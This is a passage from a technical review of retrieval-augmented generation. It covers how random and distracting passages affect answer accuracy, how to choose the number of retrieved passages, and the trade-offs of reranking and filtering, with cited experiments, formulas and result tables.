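The improved setup has also been used only on prompts with the gold passage nearest the question. Nobody in this dispute has rerun the realistic test that produced the 35% figure with a chat template and a generous output limit. The gain seems unlikely to survive such a rerun, given how low the original scores were, but the evidence against it is indirect. All five models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and none reasons at length before answering, so random documents may affect reasoning models differently.

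An earlier attempt at replication is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B five gold documents for each question in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers. They then added five other documents from one of ten bands of similarity to the question. Accuracy fell below the gold-only level of 50.7% for every band, with no consistent trend as similarity decreased. However, they put the added documents after the gold ones, which left the gold documents furthest from the question. In the original experiments, random passages hurt three of the four models in that arrangement.

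### Random documents as a control

The reproduction also confirmed the other main result of *The Power of Noise*, that distracting passages lower accuracy. In the original setup, with the gold passage nearest the question, one distracting passage reduced Llama2's accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%, and 18 reduced it to 37.9%.

Random passages show how much of a loss comes from adding text of any kind. One random passage lowered Llama2 to 48.8%, so more than half of the 13.6-point loss with one distracting passage probably came from adding a passage at all. The remaining six points are a better estimate of the harm done by the distracting passage's resemblance to the question. With 14 added passages, the score was 58.7% for random passages and 41.4% for distracting ones, a gap of 17 points.

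Mazuryk and colleagues did not repeat the distracting-passage test with their improved prompts, so the size of these losses may partly be an artefact of the earlier prompts. It is much more certain that distracting passages hurt performance, since Amiraz and colleagues also found losses with newer models.

### Kinds of noise said to help

Before the reproduction appeared, other researchers had extended the claim. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, built NoiserBench, a benchmark that sorts noise into seven types. They classed three as beneficial:

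- off-topic documents;
- text mixed with web links or computer code;
- "illegal sentences", which are strings of random words.

The four harmful types were false statements, related passages without the answer, spelling errors, and questions with a false premise. The benchmark avoids string matching by offering four options: the right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain".

Across seven question sets, adding random words alongside the gold passage raised Llama-3-8B's score from 86.6% to 89.9% and Qwen2-7B's from 86.5% to 88.1%. The researchers report results for all eight models on RGB, a set of 300 questions based on recent news. The average score there rose from 72.2% to 79.6%, but most of the rise came from Llama2-13B, which went from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained 2.3 points on average. Llama2-13B's initial score is close to what random guessing among four options would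 produce, even though the gold passage was in its prompt. This looks like another broken baseline, but the researchers don't report how many outputs were malformed, which would settle it.

Off-topic documents are the type closest to the random passages in the dispute, and the average results do not support classifying them as helpful. They lowered the eight-model average on RGB from 72.2% to 62.3%, while related passages without the answer lowered it to 66.2%. Mistral-7B fell from 80.3% to 56.7%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such documents harm weaker models, but they base their main classification on the two models that did slightly better with them. The gain from links and code may have a simpler explanation, which is that the added text repeated the evidence. The researchers had ChatGPT insert the links and code into text while keeping the information needed for the answer.

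They also suggest that noise leads to clearer reasoning and more standard answer formats. They compared outputs by hand for 100 samples from each dataset, and on average 26 were better formatted with noise and 23 without it. The difference is small, and better formatting would raise the score even if the model read the documents no better.

### Checks for a noise test

- Use the model's own chat template, and set the output limit well above the length of a full-sentence answer. Report how many outputs reach the limit at each number of documents.
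- Read a sample of raw outputs from every condition, including the one with the gold passage alone. Count placeholders, truncated answers and refusals separately from wrong answers.
- Treat a very low score on the gold passage alone as a fault to explain before adding any noise, and run that baseline more than once.
- Try at least two wordings of the instruction, one with an option to decline and one without. An effect that appears under only one of them may belong to the wording.
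- Keep the gold passage at the same distance from the question as the number of documents grows.
- When testing distracting passages, include a condition with the same number of random passages of similar length.
- Give results for each model as well as the average, and state gains in percentage points.

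## Choosing how many passages to retrieve

Retrieving more passages makes it likelier that the prompt contains the answer, but it also adds distracting text and makes the prompt longer. A simple formula shows how these effects combine at a retrieval depth of k:

accuracy(k) = h·a + (1 − h)·u

Here h is the hit rate at k, a is the model's accuracy on questions for which the prompt contains the evidence, and u is its accuracy on the rest, which it can answer only from memory or by luck. All three depend on k. The figures in this example are invented:

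| | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (h) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy with evidence (a) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy without evidence (u) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 66.9% |

The 15 extra passages bring in evidence for another 8% of questions, which adds 0.08 × (0.74 − 0.15), or 4.7 points, to overall accuracy. They also subtract 6.4 points by lowering accuracy on the 80% of questions that already had evidence (0.80 × 0.08), and 1 point by lowering it on the 20% that did not (0.20 × 0.05). The gain comes only from the 8% of questions with newly found evidence, while the loss applies to all questions. Even if u had stayed at 0.20, a fall in a from 0.82 to about 0.76 would have cancelled the gain.

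The value of a can be lower at a greater depth even if the extra passages did not distract the model. A question whose evidence ranks 15th is probably harder than one whose evidence ranks first, and it counts towards a only at the greater depth. A builder can measure any harm from the extra passages by comparing the model's accuracy at both depths on the questions that already had a hit at k = 5.

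### How accuracy rises and then falls

The best-known evidence that accuracy peaks comes from Jin and colleagues (first posted in 2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They varied the number of passages from Natural Questions given to four now-old models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the dense retriever e5, every model's accuracy rose at first and then either levelled off or fell sharply. With BM25, the weaker retriever on these questions, accuracy generally kept rising or fell only slightly.

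Both halves of the formula help explain the difference. BM25 finds relevant passages less often, so more of them remain further down its ranking, and its irrelevant passages mislead the models less. With e5, a system can avoid the decline by retrieving fewer passages.

Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was below the hit rate at every depth and with both retrievers. Jin and colleagues attribute this gap to irrelevant passages, but some of it would exist without them, because models also make mistakes when they see only the gold passage. The later decline in accuracy is better evidence that irrelevant passages do harm, and the researchers reduced it by moving the highest-ranked passages to the two ends of the prompt.

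In their 2025 study of position bias, Cuconasu and colleagues plotted hit rate and precision against the number of passages retrieved. They tested BM25 and a dense retriever, each with and without a reranker, on 500 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Hit rate levelled off early, especially with the reranker, while precision kept falling because most low-ranked passages were irrelevant. The researchers concluded that retrieving far more than 10 passages was not worthwhile, and used 5 and 10 in their experiments.

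This advice is sensible for short factual questions, but they inferred it from the retrieval curves and did not test answers at greater depths. Their reranker also reordered only the first 25 results, so it could not raise the hit rate at 25.

They found that over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the first 10 passages from the dense retriever. Further down the ranking, the average distracting effect dropped towards zero. A passage ranked 40th would therefore rarely mislead a model on its own, so it is less obvious why accuracy should keep falling at such depths.

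### Distractors, documents and length

Raising k simultaneously adds distracting passages, increases the number of separate documents, and lengthens the prompt. Tests with a gold passage and a single distractor, such as those of Amiraz and colleagues, show that distractors do harm even in a short prompt. Two other experiments try to isolate the effects of document count and prompt length.

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the number of tokens constant. They used MuSiQue, which has 20 paragraphs per question, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset with 10. They removed distracting paragraphs in stages until only the two to four supporting ones remained. At each stage, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the Wikipedia pages they came from, which kept the prompt the same length and the evidence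 in about the same place.

Most of the eight models did better with fewer documents. F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the reference, improved by 5 to 10% on average on MuSiQue and by 10 to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The effect was weaker in the smaller models, and the two Qwen2.5 models scored about the same however many documents they received. Memory cannot explain the results, because no model scored above 0.08 (out of 1) without documents.

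Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long text. Their design rules out length as the explanation, but it doesn't fully separate the number of documents from the strength of the distractors. The paragraphs they removed had been included because they resembled the question, while the replacement text only had to come from the same page as a paragraph that stayed, so it may have been easier to ignore. They also tried only one style of prompt.

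*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the effect of length. The experiments used short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with the necessary information at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and unrelated essays in between. When the prompt was extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

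The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. In the masked version, the model can attend only to the text that a short prompt would contain, but the evidence and the question are further apart.

| Model and test | No filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 84.4 | 66.5 |
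| Llama, multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.8 | 51.5 | 41.7 |
| Mistral, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 64.5 | 62.4 | 49.4 |
| Mistral, multiple choice (MMLU) | 53.8 | 49.1 | 42.0 |

Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues put blank space before the evidence and kept the evidence next to the question, so distance between the two was not the only cause. They connect the losses to earlier work suggesting that models learn some positions in a text less well than others during training.

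A passage of 100 words is about 130 tokens, so 3,750 tokens correspond to nearly 30 passages. The multiple-choice results therefore suggest that length can matter with the number of passages that real systems retrieve. But the two models are small and old, and solving a problem is different from finding a fact in a passage. Scores fell less for the larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o dropped 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple choice.

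A builder can adjust the number of documents separately from the total length of the context. Five long extracts and 20 short passages may fill the same number of tokens, and the results of Levy and colleagues suggest that the five extracts would work better if both sets contain the evidence. But retrieving fewer documents makes it more likely that the evidence will be missing.

### Whether newer models still have a peak

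GPT-4o's accuracy stayed roughly level over a wide range of retrieved text lengths before it fell. In *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) gave the model increasing amounts of retrieved text for 100 questions from each of three sets. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the reference string.

| Text in the prompt | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
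|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 49 | 83 |
| 1,000 tokens | 60 | 54 | 94 |
| 5,000 tokens | 66 | 59 | 93 |
| 10,000 tokens | 66 | 58 | 92 |
| 25,000 tokens | 67 | 62 | 93 |
| 50,000 tokens | 66 | 59 | 94 |
| Everything (about 110,000 tokens) | 45 | 41 | 61 |

Between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, the differences in accuracy are too small to mean much with 100 questions. On HotpotQA, the share of the relevant documents included in the prompt rose from 85% to 95% over this range, but accuracy did not improve. With all the text, which nearly filled its 128,000-token context window, GPT-4o did worse on two of the three sets than with no documents.

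Length alone probably didn't cause this collapse. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o on RULER, a benchmark for long prompts, and its score fell by only 2 points on one question-answering task and 8 on another as the prompt grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. RULER mostly uses random documents as filler, as Jin and colleagues point out, so its prompts may have been much less distracting.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports the most direct test of newer models. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues split 609 news articles into 256-token passages and searched them to answer questions that each need two to four facts from different articles. They gave between 4 and 200 passages to three models released in 2025. The table shows the models' accuracy when the prompt asked only for an answer, and the share of questions for which the retriever found every fact.

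| Passages | All facts found | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |

No model's score fell, even with about 51,000 tokens of retrieved text. The test has only 50 questions, so each is worth 2 points and the smaller changes in score are unreliable. But the overall rise is large for all three models.

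Distractors may still have hurt these models. In the formula, h now stands for the share of questions with complete evidence, which rises from 14% to 90%. A gain that large could hide a considerable fall in a. The table doesn't show a directly, because GPT-5 answered so many questions correctly without complete evidence. Even if it got every question right for which four passages sufficed, it must also have answered (58 − 14) / 86, or 51%, of the others correctly, whether from partial evidence, memory or luck. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen on single-fact questions, where the hit rate has little room to rise and where Jin and colleagues found the decline.

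Banerjee and colleagues also ran the test again, asking for the line numbers that supported each answer. When the number of passages rose from 4 to 200, the share of questions with both a correct answer and all the required citations fell from 34% to 22% for GPT-5, from 26% to 12% for Sonnet and from 26% to 20% for Gemini. Part of this fall comes from the scoring, which required fewer citations at smaller depths because a fact that the retriever missed has no line to cite. Still, someone who needs to check answers against their sources should consider citations as well as accuracy before choosing 200 passages.

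Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark built from full-length novels, reports that GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better with the whole book than any tested model did with retrieval. Most models became less accurate on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Retrieval systems also did worse on longer books, which suggests that harder questions or harder search, and not only longer prompts, reduced accuracy.

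By contrast, *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that accuracy peaked early in two specialist scientific fields, at three passages for materials and five for adjuvants (substances that strengthen a vaccine's effect), and then declined. The paper proposes an alternative to retrieval, but it fairly compared that alternative with retrieval using the best number of passages for each field.

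Performance therefore peaks at many more passages than before for some models and tasks, but still at a handful for others. The number of passages chosen for a 2024 model is a poor guide to the right number for its successor.

### When more depth pays

Retrieving more passages is most useful when an answer depends on several of them. If a retriever finds each required fact with probability r, and the searches succeed or fail independently, it finds all m facts with probability rᵐ. With r = 0.8, this is 64% for two facts and 41% for four. In practice the searches are not independent, and later facts are often harder to find because the question may not name the person or place that connects them.

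Banerjee and colleagues measured the gap on all 2,255 answerable questions in their news set. The best of their retrieval setups performed as follows:

| Passages | At least one fact found | All facts found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

A builder who relies on the ordinary hit rate would stop somewhere between 10 and 50 passages, when the retriever still lacks part of the evidence for most questions. For such questions, the builder should choose the number of passages by the second measure. Besides retrieving more passages, a system can search again using information from the first results.

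Questions that ask for a complete list or a count need even more passages. Taguchi and colleagues give the example "Which colleges in California have over 10,000 students?", where missing one college makes the answer incomplete. On a benchmark of such questions, they found that a fixed budget of 5,000 tokens captured 52% of the relevant text when that text totaled 5,000 tokens, but under 8% when it totaled 50,000.

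Retrieving more passages can also make up for a weak retriever, as the BM25 curves show. Better ranking is usually preferable where available, because it lets a short prompt include the evidence.

### Fixed and adaptive depth

The simplest way to choose k is to test several depths, such as 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50, on questions not used to tune the system. The questions, prompt and model should stay the same throughout. Recording h, a, u and the number of abstentions at each depth shows whether and why accuracy changes. The questions should resemble those of real users and include some that the corpus cannot answer.

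Small differences in accuracy between retrieval depths are often noise. At an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points with 500 questions and over 6 with 50. Comparing results question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference, since most questions will have the same outcome at both depths. If several depths are about equally accurate, the smallest is cheaper and faster.

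A sweep over k can also produce a false peak if longer prompts are truncated. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026), raising k from 2 to 5 increased the hit rate from 73% to 83%, but F1 peaked at 0.54 with three passages and fell to 0.43 with five. The generator, the small model FLAN-T5-base, accepted at most 512 tokens, and the prompts averaged 470 tokens at k = 5. The question came after the passages, so any prompt cut off at the end would have lost part of the question. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible cause of the drop. Comparing the longest prompts with the model's limit would show whether any were truncated.

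Even a well-chosen fixed k will be too small for some questions and too large for others. One alternative is to keep every passage whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. But scores depend on the wording of the question as well as on the passages, so a threshold that suits one question may exclude every passage for another.

Taguchi and colleagues' method, Adaptive-k, sorts the passages by similarity and looks for the largest drop between neighbouring scores instead of using a fixed threshold. It returns every passage above the drop, plus the next five as a margin. If the scores are 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.61, 0.60 and so on, with no larger drop later, the largest drop comes after the third passage and the method returns eight. It ignores drops in the lowest-ranked tenth of the passages, because cutting there would return almost everything.

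On the benchmark of list and count questions, Adaptive-k retrieved between 66% and 76% of the relevant text however much there was, while a fixed budget can't adjust to the amount. The method had little advantage on short factual questions. With GPT-4o it used just under 1,000 tokens and scored 63% on HotpotQA and 54% on Natural Questions, compared with 60% and 54% for a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens. Larger fixed budgets reached 67% and 62%.

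The method also depends heavily on the embedding model. On HotpotQA it retrieved 71% of the relevant documents with one embedding model and under 6% with another. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) reports that cutting at the largest gap removes too many passages on questions that need several facts. The passage with the second fact is often less similar to the question than the passage with the first, so it falls below the gap. *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval* (2025) looks for groups in the ranked similarity scores instead of relying on a single gap.

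Other methods use a model to estimate how much text a question needs. In Self-Route, which Taguchi and colleagues used for comparison, the generator first receives 5,000 tokens and labels them sufficient or insufficient. If they are insufficient, it receives the full text. On HotpotQA, Self-Route averaged about 28,000 tokens per question and scored 61%, while always stopping at 5,000 tokens scored 66%. On list and count questions, the generator tended to label the first 5,000 tokens sufficient when much of the relevant text was still missing.

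A classifier can choose the number of passages without a trial answer. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains one to predict how many documents each question requires. *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems* (2026) estimates the number from the question before the search, so the estimate doesn't depend on how a particular embedding model spaces its scores. The wording of a question can show that it asks for a list, but not how many passages in the corpus belong on that list. The paper therefore suggests that a system could set an initial number from the question and trim the results after the search.

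## Reranking and discarding passages

Retrieval scores mostly measure whether a passage is on topic. A reranker gives the system a better score for deciding which passages to keep. The system can then reorder the passages and keep the best k, or discard every passage that looks irrelevant, regardless of how many remain.

### Scoring one passage at a time

A cross-encoder processes the question and one passage as a single text and outputs one score for the pair. This score can therefore depend on whether a film title in the passage goes with "On the Road Again" or with another song. The system then sorts the passages by their scores.

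A language model can do the same job. Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained models to label each question and passage "true" (relevant) or "false". The passage's score is

R = exp(z_true) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false)),

where z_true and z_false are the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to the two words as the next token. With logits of 2.0 and 0.5, R is 0.82. The calculation needs one forward pass and no generated text. It also carries more information than the label, because two passages that would both receive "true" can score 0.82 and 0.97.

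The *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes another method, which scores a passage by the probability the model assigns to the question given that passage. This requires no labelled examples, but if the question is about a film, a passage about the wrong film may score as high as one about the right film.

### Ranking a whole list

Unlike these methods, a listwise reranker compares passages directly. It puts numbered passages into one prompt, and a language model outputs the numbers in order of relevance. A prompt typically holds about 20 passages, so for longer lists the system moves a window from the bottom of the list to the top. With 100 candidates and a step of 10, the model first sorts ranks 81 to 100. The best ten of these join ranks 71 to 80 in the next window, and the process repeats up to the top. A relevant passage at rank 95 can therefore reach first place.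 The procedure takes nine calls, in which the model processes 180 passages, counting repeats.

A model asked to rank passages sometimes returns something other than a valid ranking. In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o-mini did this in up to 19% of calls on a set of financial questions, nearly always when it considered none of the passages relevant. They kept the retriever's order for those windows. A production system could treat such a reply as a warning that the evidence is missing.

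### Time and computation

A cross-encoder needs more computation as the number of candidates, their length and the size of the model increase. *EviRerank* (2024) reports that RankLLaMA, a reranker built on a language model, took about 51 seconds to rerank 100 long documents. Selecting the likely evidence in each document first reduced this to 9 to 12 seconds and improved the ranking. *DoPR* (2026) compresses each document in advance into a short representation that the reranker can reuse for any question. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this preserved 97.5% of the full reranker's average ranking score.

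Listwise ranking is slow even for ordinary passages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used Qwen3-32B to rank 100 passages for each of 7,405 HotpotQA questions. This took 23.3 hours on eight GPUs, or about 11 seconds per question. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it took 11.2 hours. They note that even this smaller model is much slower than a 110-million-parameter cross-encoder.

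### Gains in answer accuracy

A better ranking is useful only if it improves the generator's answers. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,500 short factual questions. They reranked the first 25 results and placed the top passages in the prompt in ranked order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Retriever | Passages in prompt | Without reranking | With reranking | Gain |
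|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| BM25 | 10 | 54.7 | 59.9 | 5.2 |
| BGE (dense) | 5 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| BGE (dense) | 10 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 0.9 |

Reranking helps BM25 more than BGE because BM25 leaves more relevant passages just below the cutoff. With five passages in the prompt, the reranker can add missing evidence only from ranks 6 to 25, and BGE has usually put a relevant passage in the first five already. BM25's smaller gain with ten passages fits this explanation, since a deeper cutoff leaves fewer relevant passages below it.

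The 0.5-point gain for BGE amounts to eight questions, which could easily be chance. It may also understate the benefit, because reranking BGE's results gained 2.3 to 3.3 points under the other four passage orders tested.

BM25 with reranking scored well below BGE without reranking. A reranker can't recover a passage that the retriever didn't return. In a test on scientific claims, *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) reports a recall of 87.4% for the 50 candidates, which neither of the two rerankers compared could exceed. A builder with BM25 and a limited budget may therefore gain more from a better retriever than from a reranker.

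A retriever that is strong on short factual questions can still be weak on harder ones. *Rerank Before You Reason* (Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2026) tested search agents, which issue several searches before they answer, on 830 difficult questions. With the original question as the query, a modern 8-billion-parameter embedding model placed only 15% of the evidence documents in the first five results. Reranking the first 50 results with gpt-oss-120b raised this to 32%.

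Reranking also improved the agents' answers. Each search still returned five documents, but choosing them from 50 reranked candidates raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 51.2% to 63.4% at its highest reasoning effort. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy rose from 41.4% to 56.0% when the model reranked its own results. A cross-encoder with only 0.6 billion parameters raised it to 52.9%, about four-fifths of that gain. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin ran each configuration once, but differences this large on 830 questions are unlikely to be noise.

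Reranking was also a better use of time than longer reasoning. At medium reasoning effort with 50 reranked candidates, gpt-oss-120b answered 58.0% of questions correctly and took 60 seconds per question. At high effort without reranking, it answered 51.2% correctly and took 185 seconds per question.

Rerankers help much less when a passage supports the answer only by inference. In *Inferential Question Answering* (2026), five rerankers helped only marginally on such passages, and further training made the best one worse.

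### Reranking also promotes distractors

In tests by Amiraz and colleagues, the irrelevant passages in the top five positions were more distracting on average after reranking. To reach those positions, an irrelevant passage must resemble an answer closely enough that the retriever and then the more accurate reranker both rank it highly.

The table gives figures from Cuconasu and colleagues for the percentage of questions with at least one hard distractor among the retrieved passages.

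| Passages | BM25 | BM25, reranked | BGE | BGE, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.1 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 59.6 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 76.1 | 76.1 |

The last row is unaffected because the reranker only reorders the first 25 passages. It moves existing distractors up along with the relevant passages. For BM25, the added evidence clearly outweighed the added distraction, since accuracy rose by 8 points even though the share of five-passage prompts with a hard distractor rose by 12. For BGE, both changes were small.

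### How many candidates to rerank

Giving a reranker more candidates can make its results worse. In 2024, Jacob and colleagues tested five rerankers on eight collections. All five were cross-encoders or commercial models presumed to be cross-encoders. Reranking fewer than 100 documents usually helped. Beyond that, the share of relevant documents in the top ten often fell, and with thousands of candidates many rerankers did worse than a dense retriever alone.

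Some of the errors were bizarre. For a claim about how a compound binds to two ion channels, the retriever ranked the right paper first, but the reranker moved it to 35th and ranked a trial of exercise and protein drinks for older people third.

The researchers suggest that rerankers are trained on too few irrelevant texts, most of them already selected by a retriever, and so are rarely trained on completely unrelated documents. Even a small error rate also produces more errors as the list of candidates grows. A reranker that scores one irrelevant document in 1,000 too highly will make about one such error in every ten lists of 100 candidates, but about five in a single list of 5,000, which could fill half of the top ten.

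This evidence is from 2024 models, and the July 2025 revision more cautiously describes the decline as gradual. The decline also depended on the retriever. On three business collections, reranking BM25's results kept helping as the number of candidates grew. With up to 1,000 candidates, listwise ranking with GPT-4o-mini held up better than the cross-encoders.

Later rerankers can perform worse when given too many passages. The model in *ListConRanker* (2025) encodes a list of passages together and trains on about 20 at a time, and its performance drops when it receives far more. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), answers improved as the number of reranked documents rose to about 30 on one question set and 40 on HotpotQA, then levelled off or got worse. The paper suggests that a long prompt impairs the reranker itself. By contrast, Sharifymoghaddam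 and Lin used a sliding window and found gains at every step from 10 to 50 candidates. A reasonable start is to compare answer accuracy with 20, 50 and 100 candidates.

### Reasoning before the score

Since reasoning helps language models with many tasks, several teams have trained rerankers to write out their reasoning before judging a passage. This has mostly worsened the rankings of rerankers that score one passage at a time. Jedidi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with and without reasoning on the same questions, passages and labels. They measured NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top. Training with reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 62.4 to 57.4 on web search questions and from 31.0 to 27.8 on BRIGHT, a benchmark designed to require reasoning.

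The likely cause is that reasoning leads the model to a firm judgment about each passage. The model gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9 without reasoning, but almost none with it. Passages that all score near 1 are hard to rank.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found that the gap persisted in models of up to 32 billion parameters. When they tried to close it with reinforcement learning, the reasoning models became about as accurate at labelling passages as the direct ones, but their rankings still trailed by 0.3 to 3.7 points. In another test, a model gave its label both before and after its reasoning. The label was the same word each time, but on one set of web questions, ranking by the first label gave an NDCG@10 of 72.7 and ranking by the second gave 68.2. Chen and colleagues argue that written reasoning loses the fine differences between passages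 that a ranking needs.

Reasoning may help listwise rerankers, which must compare passages with one another and order them rather than judge each one separately. In Sharifymoghaddam and Lin's tests, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium improved both models' rankings of 50 candidates. These comparisons all measure ranking quality, and none shows whether a reasoning reranker leads to better answers than one that ranks without reasoning.

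### Discarding passages

The simplest filter keeps a passage if its reranker score exceeds a threshold. A yes-or-no judgment is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on R. Once the system has scored the passages, filtering them takes negligible extra computation. Lowering the threshold keeps more evidence, but it has little effect when nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1. Relevance filters are least reliable for hard distractors, which tend to score highly.

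Selection by usefulness aims at the generator's needs instead. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines the utility of passage d for model L on question q as

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅)),

the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage. For a single answer marked right or wrong, the utility is 1 if the passage corrects the model, −1 if it misleads the model and 0 if it changes nothing. A gold passage therefore has no utility when the model already knows the answer, although a reader might want it as a source. Computing the utility also requires the correct answer, so a working system has to estimate it.

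Zhang and colleagues estimate how useful passages are by having a language model write a provisional answer from a window of about 20 passages, then list the ones that were useful. The next window combines those with unseen passages, working down from the top of the ranking. They compared this selection method with listwise ranking on HotpotQA, using BGE to retrieve 100 candidates and Llama-3.1-8B to generate answers. Recall is the share of the gold passages that reached the prompt.

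| Method | Recall | Precision | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, top 5 by relevance | 80.9 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, selection by usefulness | 78.6 | 72.2 | 59.2 |
| Trained 1.7B model, top 5 by relevance | 73.0 | 29.2 | 49.7 |
| Trained 1.7B model, selection by usefulness | 63.7 | 57.7 | 53.6 |

Both selectors lost some evidence but gave the generator much cleaner prompts, and the answers improved. Selection also took about 30% as long as ranking. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, it did no better than ranking with the best choice of k.

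It is unclear how much of the gain on HotpotQA comes from judging usefulness. Each question has two gold passages, so a fixed set of five can't exceed 40% precision. The recall and precision figures imply that the selectors kept about 2.2 passages per question. Zhang and colleagues did not test keeping only the top two or three passages by relevance, which might have closed part of the gap.

### When a filter pays

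Every filter sometimes discards the gold passage. Whether it helps overall depends on how that loss compares with the benefit of removing distractors. The accuracies that Amiraz and colleagues measured for Qwen-2.5-7B on Natural Questions allow a rough calculation: 82.4% with the gold passage alone and 73.7% with a hard distractor added. The calculation also rests on these assumptions:

- Every prompt starts with the gold passage and one hard distractor.
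- The filter removes 80% of the distractors, and whether it does so is independent of whether it keeps the gold passage.
- Once the gold passage is gone, accuracy is 20%, with or without the distractor.

Without the filter, accuracy is 73.7%. If the filter keeps the gold passage, accuracy averages

0.8 × 82.4 + 0.2 × 73.7 = 80.66%.

Let g be the probability that the gold passage survives. The filter breaks even when

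80.66g + 20(1 − g) = 73.7,

so g = (73.7 − 20) / (80.66 − 20) = 53.7 / 60.66, or about 88.5%. The filter must keep the gold passage at least that often, because removing the distractor gains 8.7 points while losing the gold passage costs about 60.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Break-even survival of the gold passage |
|---|---|
| None | 88.5% |
| Filter removes every distractor | 86.1% |
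| Filter removes half of the distractors | 92.5% |
| Only half of the prompts contain a hard distractor | 94.3% |
| The distractor is weak (80.4% accuracy before filtering) | 97.4% |
| Accuracy without the gold passage is 12.8% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy without the gold passage is 39.8% | 83.0% |

Amiraz and colleagues measured the last two accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B on prompts without a relevant passage, using questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA respectively. The assumed 20% is therefore plausible, but the actual accuracy varies with the questions and the model. Even a filter that removes every distractor does more harm than good if it loses the gold passage more than about 14% of the time.

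An off-the-shelf threshold may not meet this standard. At a cutoff of 0.5, the direct 7-billion-parameter reranker of Jedidi and colleagues kept between 67% and 87% of the highly relevant passages in five sets of web questions. A lower cutoff would keep more, and the researchers had deliberately trained the model without hard negatives. Those questions also tend to have several relevant passages, so discarding one doesn't necessarily lose the answer. If two passages each contain the answer and each is independently kept 70% of the time, at least one is kept 91% of the time. But if a question needs facts from both, each must be kept about 94% of the time for both to be kept 88.5% of the time.

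Filtering can help more when the prompt contains several distractors. Zhang and colleagues' trained 1.7B selector delivered only 87% as many gold passages as the top five by relevance, but it cut irrelevant passages from about 3.5 per question to 0.9, and the answers still improved.

The calculation treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. If the generator reliably abstains when the gold passage is missing, a builder who considers wrong answers worse than abstentions can accept a lower survival rate. A system can reduce the loss by searching again when few passages survive, or by cutting sentences instead of whole passages. The builder should measure a filter's rates on questions with known gold passages and on distractors that the system's retriever returns, not on random documents.

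## Pruning and compressing text inside passages

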